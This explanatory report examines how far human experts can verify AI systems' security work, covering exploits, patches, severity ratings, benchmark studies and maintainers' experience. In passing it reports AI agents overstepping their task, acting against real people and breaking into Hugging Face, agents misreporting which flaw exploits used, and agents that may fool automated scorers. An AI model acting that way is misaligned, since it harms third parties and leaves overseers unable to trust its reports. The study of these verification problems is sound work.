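# Whether human experts can still verify what AI systems do in security-critical work

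## What is being checked, and what it means to verify it

Security-critical work is work on software or networks where a mistake can let an attacker read, change or control something they should not have access to. It includes looking for weaknesses in existing programs, showing that a weakness is real, judging how serious it is, repairing it, writing new code that a system's safety depends on, and attacking live networks with the owner's permission to test them. Until recently, people did nearly all of this work and other people checked it. AI systems now do all of these tasks, and security researchers disagree about how much human experts can still verify about the results.

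### The work and its terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone break a security rule. Most bugs are not vulnerabilities. A program that prints the wrong date has a bug, but nobody can break in through it. An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability to make software do what its owner forbids. For example, *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the AI company Anthropic's programme for securing widely used software, describes an exploit that its model Claude Mythos Preview built for wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices. The exploit used a vulnerability in how wolfSSL handles certificates, the digital credentials that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. By forging certificates with it, an attacker could put up a fake bank site that looked genuine to visitors.

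Exploits vary widely in complexity. A proof of concept, the simplest kind, shows that a vulnerability is real, and it can be a small exploit or just an input that crashes the program. Anthropic describes a much more complex one, a web browser exploit in which Mythos Preview chained four vulnerabilities to break out of two sandboxes, the compartments meant to isolate a web page's code from the rest of the machine.

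Someone then has to triage each reported vulnerability, which means deciding whether it is real, how serious it is and what to do about it. Before triage it is only a candidate, a term that Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines broadly enough to include any distinct crash or mere hypothesis that the model produced. Severity is usually rated from low to critical, and it depends on factors outside the faulty line of code, such as whether an attacker can reach that line and what they would gain.

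A patch is a code change meant to remove a vulnerability without breaking anything else. In open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, a patch needs approval from the maintainers, the people (often volunteers) who look after the project. They rely on code review, in which someone who didn't write the change examines it before the project accepts it. New code that isn't a fix goes through the same review.

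Other security work happens on running systems. An agent is an AI system that acts through tools over many steps. A security agent may scan a network, log in to machines, write its own tools and try something else when an attempt fails. It leaves a transcript, the record of its messages, tool calls and written reasoning.

### What AI systems could do by December 2026

In mid-October 2026, OpenAI ran a pipeline of AI agents on the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system used on Android phones, cloud servers and supercomputers. OpenAI's post of 4 November, *A thousand fewer paths to root*, reports 948 vulnerabilities, with a patch for each, for $1.2 million. Each vulnerability lets an ordinary user of a machine take full control of it (root access). Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes the steps. One group of agents narrowed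 more than 40 million lines of code to the 7% or so that matter for security and that low-privileged users can reach. A second group searched that code and reported 2,308 possible bugs within 12 hours. Other agents tried to trigger each bug on isolated virtual machines and succeeded with 1,724. Exploit-writing agents then used the most promising of these to make 1,169 working root exploits, which covered 948 distinct vulnerabilities once OpenAI had grouped the duplicates.

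A company reported these figures about its own unreleased model, but they have some outside support. By the end of ten days of scanning and analysis, 61 of the flaws already had a patch in the official kernel.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models by letting them attack simulated company networks. Its post *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over AISI's hardest network in every completed run, with no human help and no route in planted by the designers. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in every attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

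Several test conditions favored the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, there were no defenders to respond, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the results as "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization today". Still, the change has been quick. When OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models earlier in the year, it had found that they could discover vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but could not carry out a whole attack on a hardened target by themselves.

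Free models can also help a novice find a real vulnerability. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience, describes using two of them to find, test and report a vulnerability in a WordPress plugin with more than 40,000 active installations. The work took him six hours, and a third party confirmed the flaw 24 hours after he submitted it. Because Otto did not know at the outset what the terms in the code meant, judging the finding fell largely to whoever received it.

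### Four things an expert may have to verify

Verifying a vulnerability report means checking both that the flaw exists and that it is as serious as stated. In May 2026 Anthropic gave figures for 1,752 findings in open-source projects that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all of them from outside security firms, confirmed 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as high or critical, so nearly a third of the real flaws deserved a lower rating than the model gave them. "Real" is also a broad category. On its public dashboard of findings, Anthropic (2026) counts as true positives flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that a maintainer will probably never fix, for instance because attackers can't normally reach the code. It also acknowledges that a firm may have misjudged a finding.

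An expert who wrongly approves a vulnerability report mostly wastes maintainers' time. That is a real cost, since some maintainers are so stretched that they have asked Anthropic to slow down its disclosures, and an overrated report may push a more dangerous one down the queue. (The opposite mistake, dismissing a true report, leaves open a hole that someone else may find.)

To verify a patch, an expert has to judge whether any input can still trigger the flaw and whether the rest of the program works as it did before. If the expert approves a patch that doesn't fix the flaw, the software's owners will believe the vulnerability is gone and stop looking for it. This can be worse than having no patch, because a public fix shows attackers where to look. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI expects that even less capable models may be able to write exploits once someone has disclosed a flaw.

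New code is harder to check in one respect, because the reviewer has no reported flaw to start from and must judge whether the code contains any. If the reviewer approves vulnerable code, the vulnerability goes out to every user and nobody knows to look for it. Such mistakes can last for decades. Anthropic says Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known primarily for its security.

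An agent's conduct has to be checked separately from its results, because an agent that finds a genuine vulnerability may have accessed machines it had no permission to touch along the way. *GPT‑6 Cyber*, OpenAI's announcement of a model for security researchers, lists two aims of training: to find and validate exploitable vulnerabilities, and to stay within the scope that researchers set. To verify conduct, an expert has to establish what the agent did and whether anyone had authorised it, usually from the transcript and the logs of the systems involved.

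A wrong approval here can cause irreversible harm. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how agents in one of the institute's own cyber evaluations went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests in response. Other organisations also had incidents in 2026, including one in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

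### When a check counts as verification

Someone can sign off on any of these things without having learned much about them. A sign-off amounts to meaningful verification only if bad work would probably fail the check, the check does not rely on what the AI system reports about its own work, and the people responsible have the money, time and skill to do it.

An early run of OpenAI's Linux pipeline shows why AI agents' reports need independent checks. The agents reported 200 successful root exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of them had reached root through a different vulnerability from the one OpenAI had assigned, according to Help Net Security. Those 20 exploits worked, so a reviewer who tested only for root access would have passed them, but the claim about which flaw each one demonstrated was false. A maintainer who relied on that claim could have spent time on a bug nobody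 had shown to be dangerous while the vulnerability actually exploited remained unpatched. OpenAI tightened the agents' task rules and added a separate check that each exploit uses the assigned bug. Such a check can be automated and still be independent, as long as the agent being checked cannot influence it.

The work of checking is easy to overlook because quoted prices usually cover only producing the results. OpenAI's $1.2 million, about $1,280 for each Linux flaw, covers only API credits, the fees for running the model. It excludes the time security researchers spend reviewing every exploit, patch and severity rating before anything goes to the kernel's maintainers. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy, Anthropic aims to send human-reviewed reports where it can, at a pace maintainers can handle. The company says independent human triage and review is the step that limits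 how fast it discloses vulnerabilities.

These requirements are hard to meet together. A line-by-line audit by outside specialists would catch a lot of bad work without relying on the AI's account of itself, but it may be impractical for a thousand patches. Asking a model whether its own patch is correct takes almost no effort, but the answer provides almost no evidence.

The value of a check depends on how likely it is to fail on bad work. As an invented example, suppose an AI system submits 100 code changes, 10 of which are flawed. A reviewer passes all the sound changes and has a detection rate of 40%, where the detection rate is the share of flaws present that a reviewer finds. She stops 4 flawed changes and approves 96 changes, of which 6 (6.25%) are flawed. Without review, 10% would be flawed, so her work reduces the share of flawed changes by well under half. At a detection rate of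 90%, she would approve 91 changes, of which one (about 1.1%) would be flawed.

In general, if a share *p* of the changes is flawed and the reviewer's detection rate is *d*, the flawed share of what she approves is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

Before review, the odds that a given change is flawed are 1 to 9. The reviewer's approval multiplies those odds by (1 − *d*), which gives 1 to 15 for the weaker reviewer and 1 to 90 for the stronger one.

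An approval can also lose value without any change in the reviewer. If 20 of the 100 changes are flawed instead of 10, the reviewer who finds 40% of flaws approves 92 changes, of which 12, or about 13%, are flawed. If the system submits ten times as many changes at the original quality, she lets through 60 flawed ones instead of 6, even if she stays as careful as before, and an attacker may need only one. It is also generous to assume that she approves every sound change. The detection rate doesn't count sound changes that are rejected, so a reviewer who rejected everything would have a perfect rate but be useless.

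### Five positions and what divides them

Views on what experts can still verify fall into roughly five positions, though one person may hold different ones for patches and for agents.

- Test the results: an expert can run the exploit, apply the patch and run the exploit again, and need not understand how the AI system arrived at either.
- Rely on expert judgement: tests cover only what somebody thought to test, so experienced people must still read the code and decide what a result means.
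- Hand review to machines: people are too few and too slow, so other AI systems should do most of the checking, despite the danger of correlated errors (mistakes that two checkers tend to make on the same cases, so that the second adds little).
- Check proofs: critical code should come with a formal proof, a mathematical argument, checked by a program, that the code meets its specification, which is a precise statement of what it must and must not do.
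- Accept that people can no longer follow what agents do: whatever an expert can establish about a single patch, days of activity by many agents on live networks are beyond anyone's power to review.

The disagreement depends largely on three questions of fact. The first is how well people find security flaws, alone and with AI help. If the true detection rate is nearer 90% than 40%, the case for expert judgement is strong. If it is nearer 40%, tests, machine reviewers and proofs all look better by comparison. The second is whether checking can keep up with the volume of work, since even a reviewer who finds nearly every flaw can't catch those in changes she never reviews. The third is whether checking gets harder as systems become more capable and harder to read. Those who favour testing expect little change in how well it works, because an exploit either gives root access or it doesn't,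 whoever wrote it. People who doubt that anyone can follow what agents do expect checking by reading transcripts to get steadily worse.

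## The case for testing results: exploits that run and patches that hold

An exploit needs only one input that makes a program do something its owner forbids. One successful run proves that such an input exists, even if nobody can follow how the model found it.

In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, the security researcher Sean Heelan (2026) describes how he had agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 write exploits for a previously unknown vulnerability in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript code. The agents wrote more than 40 distinct exploits across six scenarios with different defences and goals. No human had to judge whether the exploits worked, because each could be tested by trying to do what it was meant to allow. In some scenarios, the exploit had to start a shell, a program that takes commands for the operating system. Heelan's test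 program listened on a network port, ran the exploit and then sent a command to connect to that port. QuickJS normally can't open network connections or start other programs, so a connection meant that the exploit had worked.

Heelan's hardest task shows that checking an exploit takes little understanding of how it works. GPT-5.2 had to write a given text to a file, although Heelan had removed every file function from QuickJS and turned on several layers of defence. The model's solution chained seven function calls through code that runs when a program exits. Heelan had not seen the approach before and found no description of it online, but anyone can check whether the file contains the right text.

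In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic describe spending several days verifying two Linux exploits by Claude Mythos Preview and writing up how they work. They still expected their explanation to contain some mistakes, but they were much surer that the exploits were correct, because running them gave root access.

Heelan adds that QuickJS is far smaller and simpler than the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox. That limits what his experiment can show about the agents, but the same kind of check would work on a browser. The need to run the exploit on a copy of the target is a more serious restriction. Intruders on a live network can't rehearse everything in advance, and one wrong move may get them thrown out. An expert can't verify what an agent did there by rerunning the result.

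### Reproducing an exploit

The tester first builds a clean copy of the software on an isolated machine, using the exact version named in the report. Nothing the AI system changed while it worked should carry over. This also protects the check from agents that try to fool an automated scorer.

She then runs the reported input. How it enters the product matters, because a model could write a small program that calls an internal function with absurd values, and the resulting crash would prove nothing about what an attacker can do. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet et al., 2026), a system in which one AI agent attacks a program and another repairs it, therefore accepts an exploit only if it enters through a real entry point of the product and produces an observable security effect.

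To check whether an exploit causes a memory error, testers can run it against a version of the program built with AddressSanitizer, a tool that halts the program and reports the error when the program touches memory it shouldn't. For other kinds of harm, testers can plant a secret, such as a long random string in a file the attacker has no right to read. The string is too long to guess, so an exploit that returns it must have read the file.

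The last step is to run the same input on a version without the flaw. If that version fails too, the report has misidentified the cause or the test is broken. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes a two-sided form of this check, in which the exploit must work on the original program, stop working once the patch is applied, and work again once the patch is removed. All 23 patches in its small trial passed. However, the AI agent transcribed the outcomes of its own runs and nobody reran them, so the results lack independent confirmation.

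A careless tester can misread the result of each step. Some flaws appear only when two operations happen to coincide, so Le, Shi and Xing (2026) run every proof of concept ten times in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*. A run without a crash may mean that the program never started. Iranmanesh and colleagues record three outcomes (reproduced, blocked and inconclusive) so that a failed build or a timeout doesn't count as evidence of safety.

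Comparing two versions can also wrongly confirm a proof of concept. *PoCo* (2025), which has AI agents write exploits for smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), gives the example of a vulnerability that takes two steps to trigger. A proof of concept that completes only the first step never reaches the flaw, but if the patch blocks that step, the proof of concept stops working and appears to be confirmed. The 20 Linux exploits that reached root through the wrong vulnerability were also misattributed, but unlike this proof of concept, they did real harm.

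### How reported flaws fared under expert checking

When a tool like AddressSanitizer can check AI findings, they have held up very well. Carlini and colleagues sent Firefox's developers 112 memory-safety bugs found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and every one was real. They had also seen no false positives in FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing library. Requiring every report to include a crashing input would keep out most fabricated reports, such as those people have sent to the maintainers of the download tool curl.

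In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues reported that expert contractors had reviewed 198 of Mythos Preview's vulnerability reports by hand. The experts gave exactly the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and came within one level of it in 98%. The researchers wrote that if that agreement held for the unreviewed findings, the model had found over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity. In *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch*, Tom's Hardware objected that this was a large claim to extrapolate from 198 reviews.

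The larger sample published in May partly supports the objection. Reviewers confirmed 62.4% of its 1,752 findings as high or critical severity. They judged 1,587 of the findings to be real flaws but rated 493 of those, or 31%, below high. In April, the experts had disagreed with the model's exact rating in only 11% of cases.

The two samples aren't directly comparable, because everything in the May sample already had one of the top two ratings. Most errors there would therefore be overestimates, and many of the 493 may have been only one level too high. Even so, the sample of 198 reports made the model's ratings look better than they were. Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 findings that the model had rated high or critical, and still estimated that nearly 3,900 serious flaws would be confirmed.

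### Why severity is harder to test than existence

A crash proves that a flaw exists, but the flaw's severity can vary between systems because it also depends on the defences around it. For example, Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg that lets an attacker write a few bytes outside the proper area of memory. AddressSanitizer can confirm the out-of-bounds write, but Carlini and colleagues judged that the flaw would be hard to turn into a working exploit and did not consider it critical.

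Tests can still help, because a working exploit establishes a minimum severity. The same team describes a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system, that lets anyone on the internet take full control of a machine running its file-sharing server. Someone reading the source code might well have dismissed the flaw, because compilers can place a check value (a canary) next to a buffer so that the program notices an overflow. But FreeBSD's compiler setting added canaries only to functions with character arrays, and this buffer was an array of integers. The team discovered the missing defence only because the model tried to exploit the flaw and succeeded.

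Automated tools can underrate flaws too. In 2024, the testing tool Syzkaller found a bug in the Linux kernel and classified it as an improper read, because its memory checker flags only the first bad access. The kernel then wrote to the same wrong location, and Mythos Preview turned that write into an exploit that gains root access. The exploit needs a permission that isn't granted on most hardened machines, so a single severity rating couldn't be right for every Linux system.

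A failed attempt to exploit a flaw doesn't set an upper limit on how serious the flaw is. Mythos Preview found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that cloud providers use to keep customers' systems apart. It could use the flaw to crash the host but could not build a full exploit. A better model or a more patient attacker might manage it. No number of failed attempts can prove that a flaw is not serious, because that claim means no exploit of a certain kind exists, and a single success would disprove it.

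Some vulnerabilities, such as logic flaws, don't cause a crash. A logic flaw is a gap between what the code does and what its security rules require. For example, a login page might let someone in without a password. The program runs normally and accesses only its own memory, so AddressSanitizer detects nothing. Cryptographic flaws are often logic flaws. When wolfSSL accepted a forged certificate, the software continued as if the certificate were genuine. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their near-perfect means of validation doesn't work for logic flaws.

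Such flaws are still testable if somebody can state what should never happen. A tester can forge a certificate and see whether the library accepts it, or try to open an administrator's page without a password. But in less obvious cases, such as whether a project's guest user may see the names of its private files, the developers themselves may disagree about the rule.

### Why a patch is harder to verify than an exploit

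Showing that a patch is correct requires much more than showing that an exploit works. *PoCo* notes that an exploit needs to exercise only one path to the flaw, whereas a correct patch has to block all of them. The patch must also leave the program otherwise working as before.

Suppose a program copies a message into a buffer that holds 32 bytes. The sender states the message's length, and the program trusts it. An AI system reports the flaw with a test input of length 40, which overflows the buffer by 8 bytes, and then proposes a patch that adds the first of these two lines:

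```
if (length > 32) return ERROR;
copy(buffer, message, length);
```

The patched program rejects the test input and still accepts ordinary messages of 5, 20 or 32 bytes, so the project's existing tests pass. A careful tester might then try every length from 0 to a million and see nothing wrong.

If an attacker sends a length of −1, the message passes the check, because the program stores lengths as signed numbers and −1 is not greater than 32. But the copying function treats its length as an unsigned number, which can't be negative. On a 64-bit machine, it reads the same bits as 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 and starts to copy that many bytes into a 32-byte buffer, which at the very least crashes the program. The correct patch rejects lengths below 0 as well as above 32.

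Real patches fail in a similar way. *Well Begun is Half Done* (2025), a paper on automated repair, describes an AI patch for CVE-2017-7600, a flaw involving a number too large for its data type. The patch stopped the test exploit by checking that a pointer wasn't null, but didn't check whether the value exceeded the upper limit.

People write patches like this too. Iranmanesh and colleagues describe one in plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. A file name in an archive could lead out of the destination folder, so unpacking the archive would write a file elsewhere on the machine. In 2016 the developers added a check that the file's full path begins with the folder's path. For a folder called `/tmp/x/target`, the check correctly stopped files headed for `/tmp/x`. But it compared only characters, and `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f` also begins with `/tmp/x/target`, so an attacker could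 still write into a neighbouring folder. The developers fixed this more than nine years later by comparing against the folder's path with a slash on the end.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Finite tests can't prove a patch correct, because untested inputs remain. Nor can anyone build an automatic checker that always determines correctly whether a program has a bad input. This follows from Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. The theorem is that if some programs have a given property of behaviour and others lack it, no general procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

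The idea of the proof carries over to buffer overflows. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever write outside a buffer. Take any program P and build a second one that runs P inside a safe simulator and then, if P finishes, deliberately overflows a buffer. The second program overflows exactly when P finishes. The checker could therefore tell whether any program ever finishes, and Alan Turing had already proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that. (Strictly, Rice's theorem concerns the outputs a program gives for its inputs, but this version of the argument covers memory errors as well.)

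The theorem rules out only a single method that works for all programs, so an expert can still prove that a particular program is safe. In the toy case, a length that passes the corrected check lies between 0 and 32, so the copy always fits. Formal proof extends this kind of reasoning to larger programs, provided somebody has written a specification. An automatic checker can also be useful even if it sometimes answers "don't know" or rejects a few safe programs.

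The theorem also doesn't prevent anyone from finding flaws that exist. A tester with unlimited time could try every input in turn, giving each a little longer on every pass, and would eventually find any input that causes a crash. If no such input exists, the search never ends. Real computers have finite memory, which in principle makes the search finite, but a single kilobyte has 2^8192 possible states, too many to search in practice.

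### How AI patches do under stronger tests

Two studies from autumn 2026 measured how often AI-written patches that stop the known exploit are wrong in some other way. In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 11 AI agents 213 patching tasks from 32 C and C++ projects. They first ran each patched program on the original crashing input. They then tried related inputs that crashed the vulnerable program, to see whether the patch had removed the flaw or only blocked one route to it. Finally, they checked whether the patched program passed the project's own tests and gave the same output on harmless inputs as a version with a hand-checked fix.

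On average, 83.1% of patches stopped the original crash, but the agents solved only 45.3% of tasks when patches had to pass every check. The table gives the results for two of the best general-purpose agents and for the top three systems from the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a contest in automated bug-finding and repair run by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

| Agent | Stops the original crash | Also stops related crashes | Passes every check |
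|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis (AIxCC) | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |
| Buttercup (AIxCC) | 72.3% | 58.2% | 42.7% |
| RoboDuck (AIxCC) | 46.5% | 39.9% | 29.6% |

When the researchers raised Codex's spending limit from $5 to $25 per task, its success rate rose only from 59.2% to 61.5%.

The most common mistake was to fix the symptom rather than the cause. In one case, the compiler for the programming language mruby miscounted a function's arguments, and the program crashed later when a text function tried to read them. An AI agent added a check to the text function but didn't fix the compiler, so a similar operation on lists could still trigger the flaw. Other patches removed a feature along with the bug. In nDPI, a tool for analysing network traffic, Buttercup stopped an overflow by deleting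 the whole block of code that extracted information about encrypted connections.

These success rates probably understate how well agents would do on ordinary vulnerabilities. Shen and colleagues deliberately chose flaws whose proper fix lies outside the functions named in the crash report, so agents that patch where the crash occurs were bound to struggle.

Le and colleagues did not select their cases that way and still found a large gap. They collected 112 past bugs from 84 projects in C/C++, Go and Rust, and tested each patch with the tests that the original developers had written alongside their own fix. With Claude Opus 4.7, 90.2% of the patches stopped the known crash but only 60.7% passed the developers' tests, so about a third of the patches that stopped the crash failed to behave as the developers intended. The projects' older tests would have flagged few problems, since 94.6% of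 the patches passed them.

But a patch can fail the developers' tests and still close the security hole. In PHP, a language for websites, the function `range()` crashed when a caller mixed certain types of value. One possible patch refuses mixed types altogether. It stops the crash and passes PHP's older tests, but it refuses `range(9.9, '0')`, a legitimate call that the official fix still allows. A maintainer would reject the patch because it breaks working websites, even though an attacker could no longer exploit the flaw. Le and colleagues' figures don't separate failures of this kind from patches that leave a program open to attack.

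The P2Patch study, by Iranmanesh and colleagues, tested security more directly, using 101 known vulnerabilities in C/C++ and Java programs. Once an AI patch had blocked the first exploit for a vulnerability, an attacking agent tried to find a different exploit for the same weakness. The researchers counted only exploits that ran successfully, and the agent found one in 41% of runs. A tester who replayed only the first exploit would have approved the patches that failed in those runs.

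Some earlier evidence comes from AIxCC, though this report has it only second-hand. Shen and colleagues cite a study in which patches from the team behind Atlantis and from Claude Code could pass all the automatic checks, yet 16% to 38% of the patches still changed the program incorrectly.

All of these studies rely on known or artificial flaws, and agents may have seen the official fix for a known one during training. Shen and colleagues found that about a quarter of agents' patches on an existing benchmark of public vulnerabilities closely resembled the developers' own. They therefore moved old flaws into newer versions of the software and rewrote the surrounding code, after which near-copies almost disappeared. Agents that can go online may not need to have seen the fix in training. Le and colleagues watched one search the web for a bug, download the official fix and reproduce its approach.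 High scores on public vulnerabilities may therefore be a poor guide to how well agents patch flaws that nobody has fixed before.

*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared automated tests with the judgement of maintainers. Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes, nearly all of which had passed a popular benchmark's automated tests, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. They didn't know whether a person or an AI system had written each change. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR adjusted its results for how strict and inconsistent maintainers are. After the adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

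This evidence is only partly relevant to security. The changes were ordinary bug fixes and features, and maintainers rejected some for poor style. Each agent had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor could have revised the work after feedback, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. But maintainers also rejected some changes that did not fix the problem or that broke other code, and the tests had missed both kinds of failure.

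### How far fuzzing and differential testing narrow the gap

Supporters of testing can reply that these results count only against weak tests. Replaying one exploit and running a project's existing test suite is close to the minimum a tester could do. Fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watches for crashes, is much more thorough. In the toy case, a fuzzer that chose 32-bit lengths at random would pick a negative one half the time, so its chance of missing the hole ten times in a row would be 1 in 1,024.

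Starting from the known exploit helps testers find other inputs that trigger the same flaw. Shen and colleagues ran two fuzzers for ten minutes each. One followed the path of the original exploit before branching off, and it typically found 33 new crashing inputs per vulnerability. The other explored the program more generally and typically found only 4. These extra inputs exposed the patches that blocked only one route to a flaw.

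Fuzzing is less likely to find a flaw that only a very unusual input triggers. The FFmpeg flaw appears only when a video frame has at least 65,536 slices, the sections into which the format divides a picture, while real videos use a handful. Security researchers have fuzzed FFmpeg extensively and written whole papers on how to do it, but they missed the flaw for 16 years.

An attacking AI agent can search more purposefully because it can read the patch and look for what its writer overlooked. P2Patch repeats the process, and each new exploit becomes a test that later versions of the patch must pass. To measure the benefit, Iranmanesh and colleagues held back a set of exploits that neither agent saw. Patches that Claude Code wrote in a single pass blocked 78.1% of the attacks that the official fix also blocks, and P2Patch raised this to 84.7%. For attacks that get past the official fix, the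 share blocked rose from 42.1% to 62.5%. Adversarial testing improved the patches, but about 15% of the attacks that the official fix blocks still worked.

Differential testing checks whether the rest of a program still works after a patch. The tester runs two versions of the program on the same harmless inputs and compares their outputs. When Shen and colleagues left this comparison out, the agents' success rates rose by 8.1 percentage points on average, because patches that changed the program's behaviour now passed. The researchers inspected all 18 Codex patches that had failed only this comparison and found that every one was wrong.

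The results for Codex allow a rough estimate of how many bad patches the stronger tests catch. Of its 213 patches, 207 stopped the original crash, and 126 of those passed every check. The researchers then reviewed the 126 by hand and found that 7.1% of them, about nine, still left part of the underlying flaw in place. If the tests were right to reject the other 81 of the 207, about 90 of the 207 patches were bad, or 43%. The stronger tests caught 81 of those 90, or 90%, and reduced the bad share of approved patches from 43% to 7%.

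Supporters can also point out that human patches have flaws. *SoK: Towards Effective Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Li, Shezan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, cites a finding that about 12% of security patches are defective (7% don't fully fix the vulnerability and 5% introduce a new one). Even a faulty patch may be useful for a while. *SoK: Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined automatically generated patches that passed tests but were incorrect. It concluded that such patches from one family of repair tools could temporarily protect against attack while developers made the small changes needed for a proper fix. This use is reasonable as long as nobody marks the vulnerability as closed before the proper fix is in place.

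The 90% detection rate is harder to match outside a study, however. Shen and colleagues had a correct patch for every flaw, which they used to sort harmful inputs from harmless ones and to establish what the program should output. A maintainer with a new vulnerability has no correct patch yet. She can compare the patched program with the vulnerable one instead, but a good patch may change the program's output on purpose. In mruby, the correct fix changes how the compiler passes arguments, so some programs that used to run without crashing but give wrong answers now give right ones. The comparison would flag every such program, and the maintainer would have to know how mruby is meant to behave to tell that the new answers are right.

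## The case for expert judgement

People who favour expert judgement think most security decisions, like the one about mruby, depend on knowing how a system is supposed to work. A test can show what a program does, but whether that is a vulnerability depends on who can reach the code, what the project promises its users and how they run it. Nobody has written much of this down, and the people who know it have usually maintained the software for years.

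Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and has led it for almost thirty years, holds this view, and several Linux kernel maintainers hold a similar one. Trail of Bits, a company that audits software for security flaws, has built a programme around it. None of them rejects AI. In *A human in control*, Stenberg (2026) places himself between people who let agents merge code unread and people who oppose all use of AI. curl's maintainers use AI tools to search for bugs and comment on proposed changes, but a person decides which changes to accept.

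### When a bug counts as a vulnerability

The kernel's maintainers recently wrote down part of their answer in *The Linux Kernel threat model*, a page of the kernel's documentation that sets out Linux's security guarantees. For example, an ordinary user can keep files private from other ordinary users and can't alter the kernel's memory. A bug that breaks one of these guarantees is a vulnerability. The page also lists many kinds of bug that don't count as vulnerabilities, although developers should still fix them.

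One kind involves mounting, which means attaching a disk or disk image so that the system can read its files. A malicious image may trigger a memory error in the kernel, which a testing tool would flag like any other. The maintainers treat it as an ordinary bug, because mounting normally requires an administrator's privileges and administrators are responsible for what they mount. But if a company sold a version of Linux that automatically mounted any USB stick a visitor plugged in, an attacker would no longer need an administrator, and the company might reasonably call the same bug a vulnerability. The kernel's developers accept that distributors have their own threat models.

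Other exclusions require a sense of proportion. An attack doesn't count if the effort it takes vastly outweighs what the attacker could gain. The page's example is building a working keyboard emulator to recover seven leftover bytes of memory. A test can confirm that the bytes leak, but somebody has to decide whether they are worth the effort of recovering.

The maintainers wrote the page because of automated bug-hunting. In *Documentation*, the May message proposing the page, Tarreau (2026) explained that such tools were increasing the number of security reports, even though most of the bugs should have gone through the normal process. According to a companion text on the Linux kernel mailing list, many AI-generated reports show no understanding of the threat model and invent theoretical consequences at length.

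Some of the findings are wrong. In a thread with gregkh (2026), the account of the senior kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman, a reader quoted him as writing in August that language models are very good at finding suspected security issues in the kernel, but that at least a third of their results are "flat out wrong or harmful". This is one maintainer's estimate, and it may not apply to a pipeline like OpenAI's, which discards a suspected bug unless an agent can trigger it.

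### How the reports to curl changed

curl is a good place to see the difference between a true report and a correct security judgement, because Stenberg has published figures throughout. The project began paying for vulnerability reports in April 2019. By the time it stopped, it had confirmed 87 vulnerabilities this way and paid more than $100,000, according to Stenberg, in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*.

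Once language models became widely available, people used them to write reports about flaws that didn't exist. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), the slides for a talk in October 2026, examines one such report. The report attributed the flaw to a function that was not in curl. It also included a session from gdb, a tool for inspecting a program as it runs, but the session, the crash and the contents of the processor's registers were all invented. By May 2025 Stenberg had lost patience, and Willison (2025) quotes his announcement that curl would instantly ban anyone who submitted what the team judged to be AI slop.

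Early in 2026, seven more reports arrived within sixteen hours. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] January 16, 2026*, recalls that some described real bugs and took a long time to handle, but none identified a vulnerability. The bounty ended on 31 January. curl also left HackerOne, the service through which it received reports, but returned in March after finding GitHub inadequate for receiving them.

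The reports that arrived after March were much better. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that 15–16% turned out to be vulnerabilities. That was at or slightly above the share in 2024, before AI reports lowered it. Reports were also arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Asked what had changed, Stenberg, who is known on social media as bagder (2026), replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

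When curl stopped paying bounties, people had less reason to send it junk, but that doesn't explain why so many more good reports arrived. In an informal poll by Stenberg, maintainers from more than two dozen projects said they were seeing the same trend, so better tools probably account for most of the increase.

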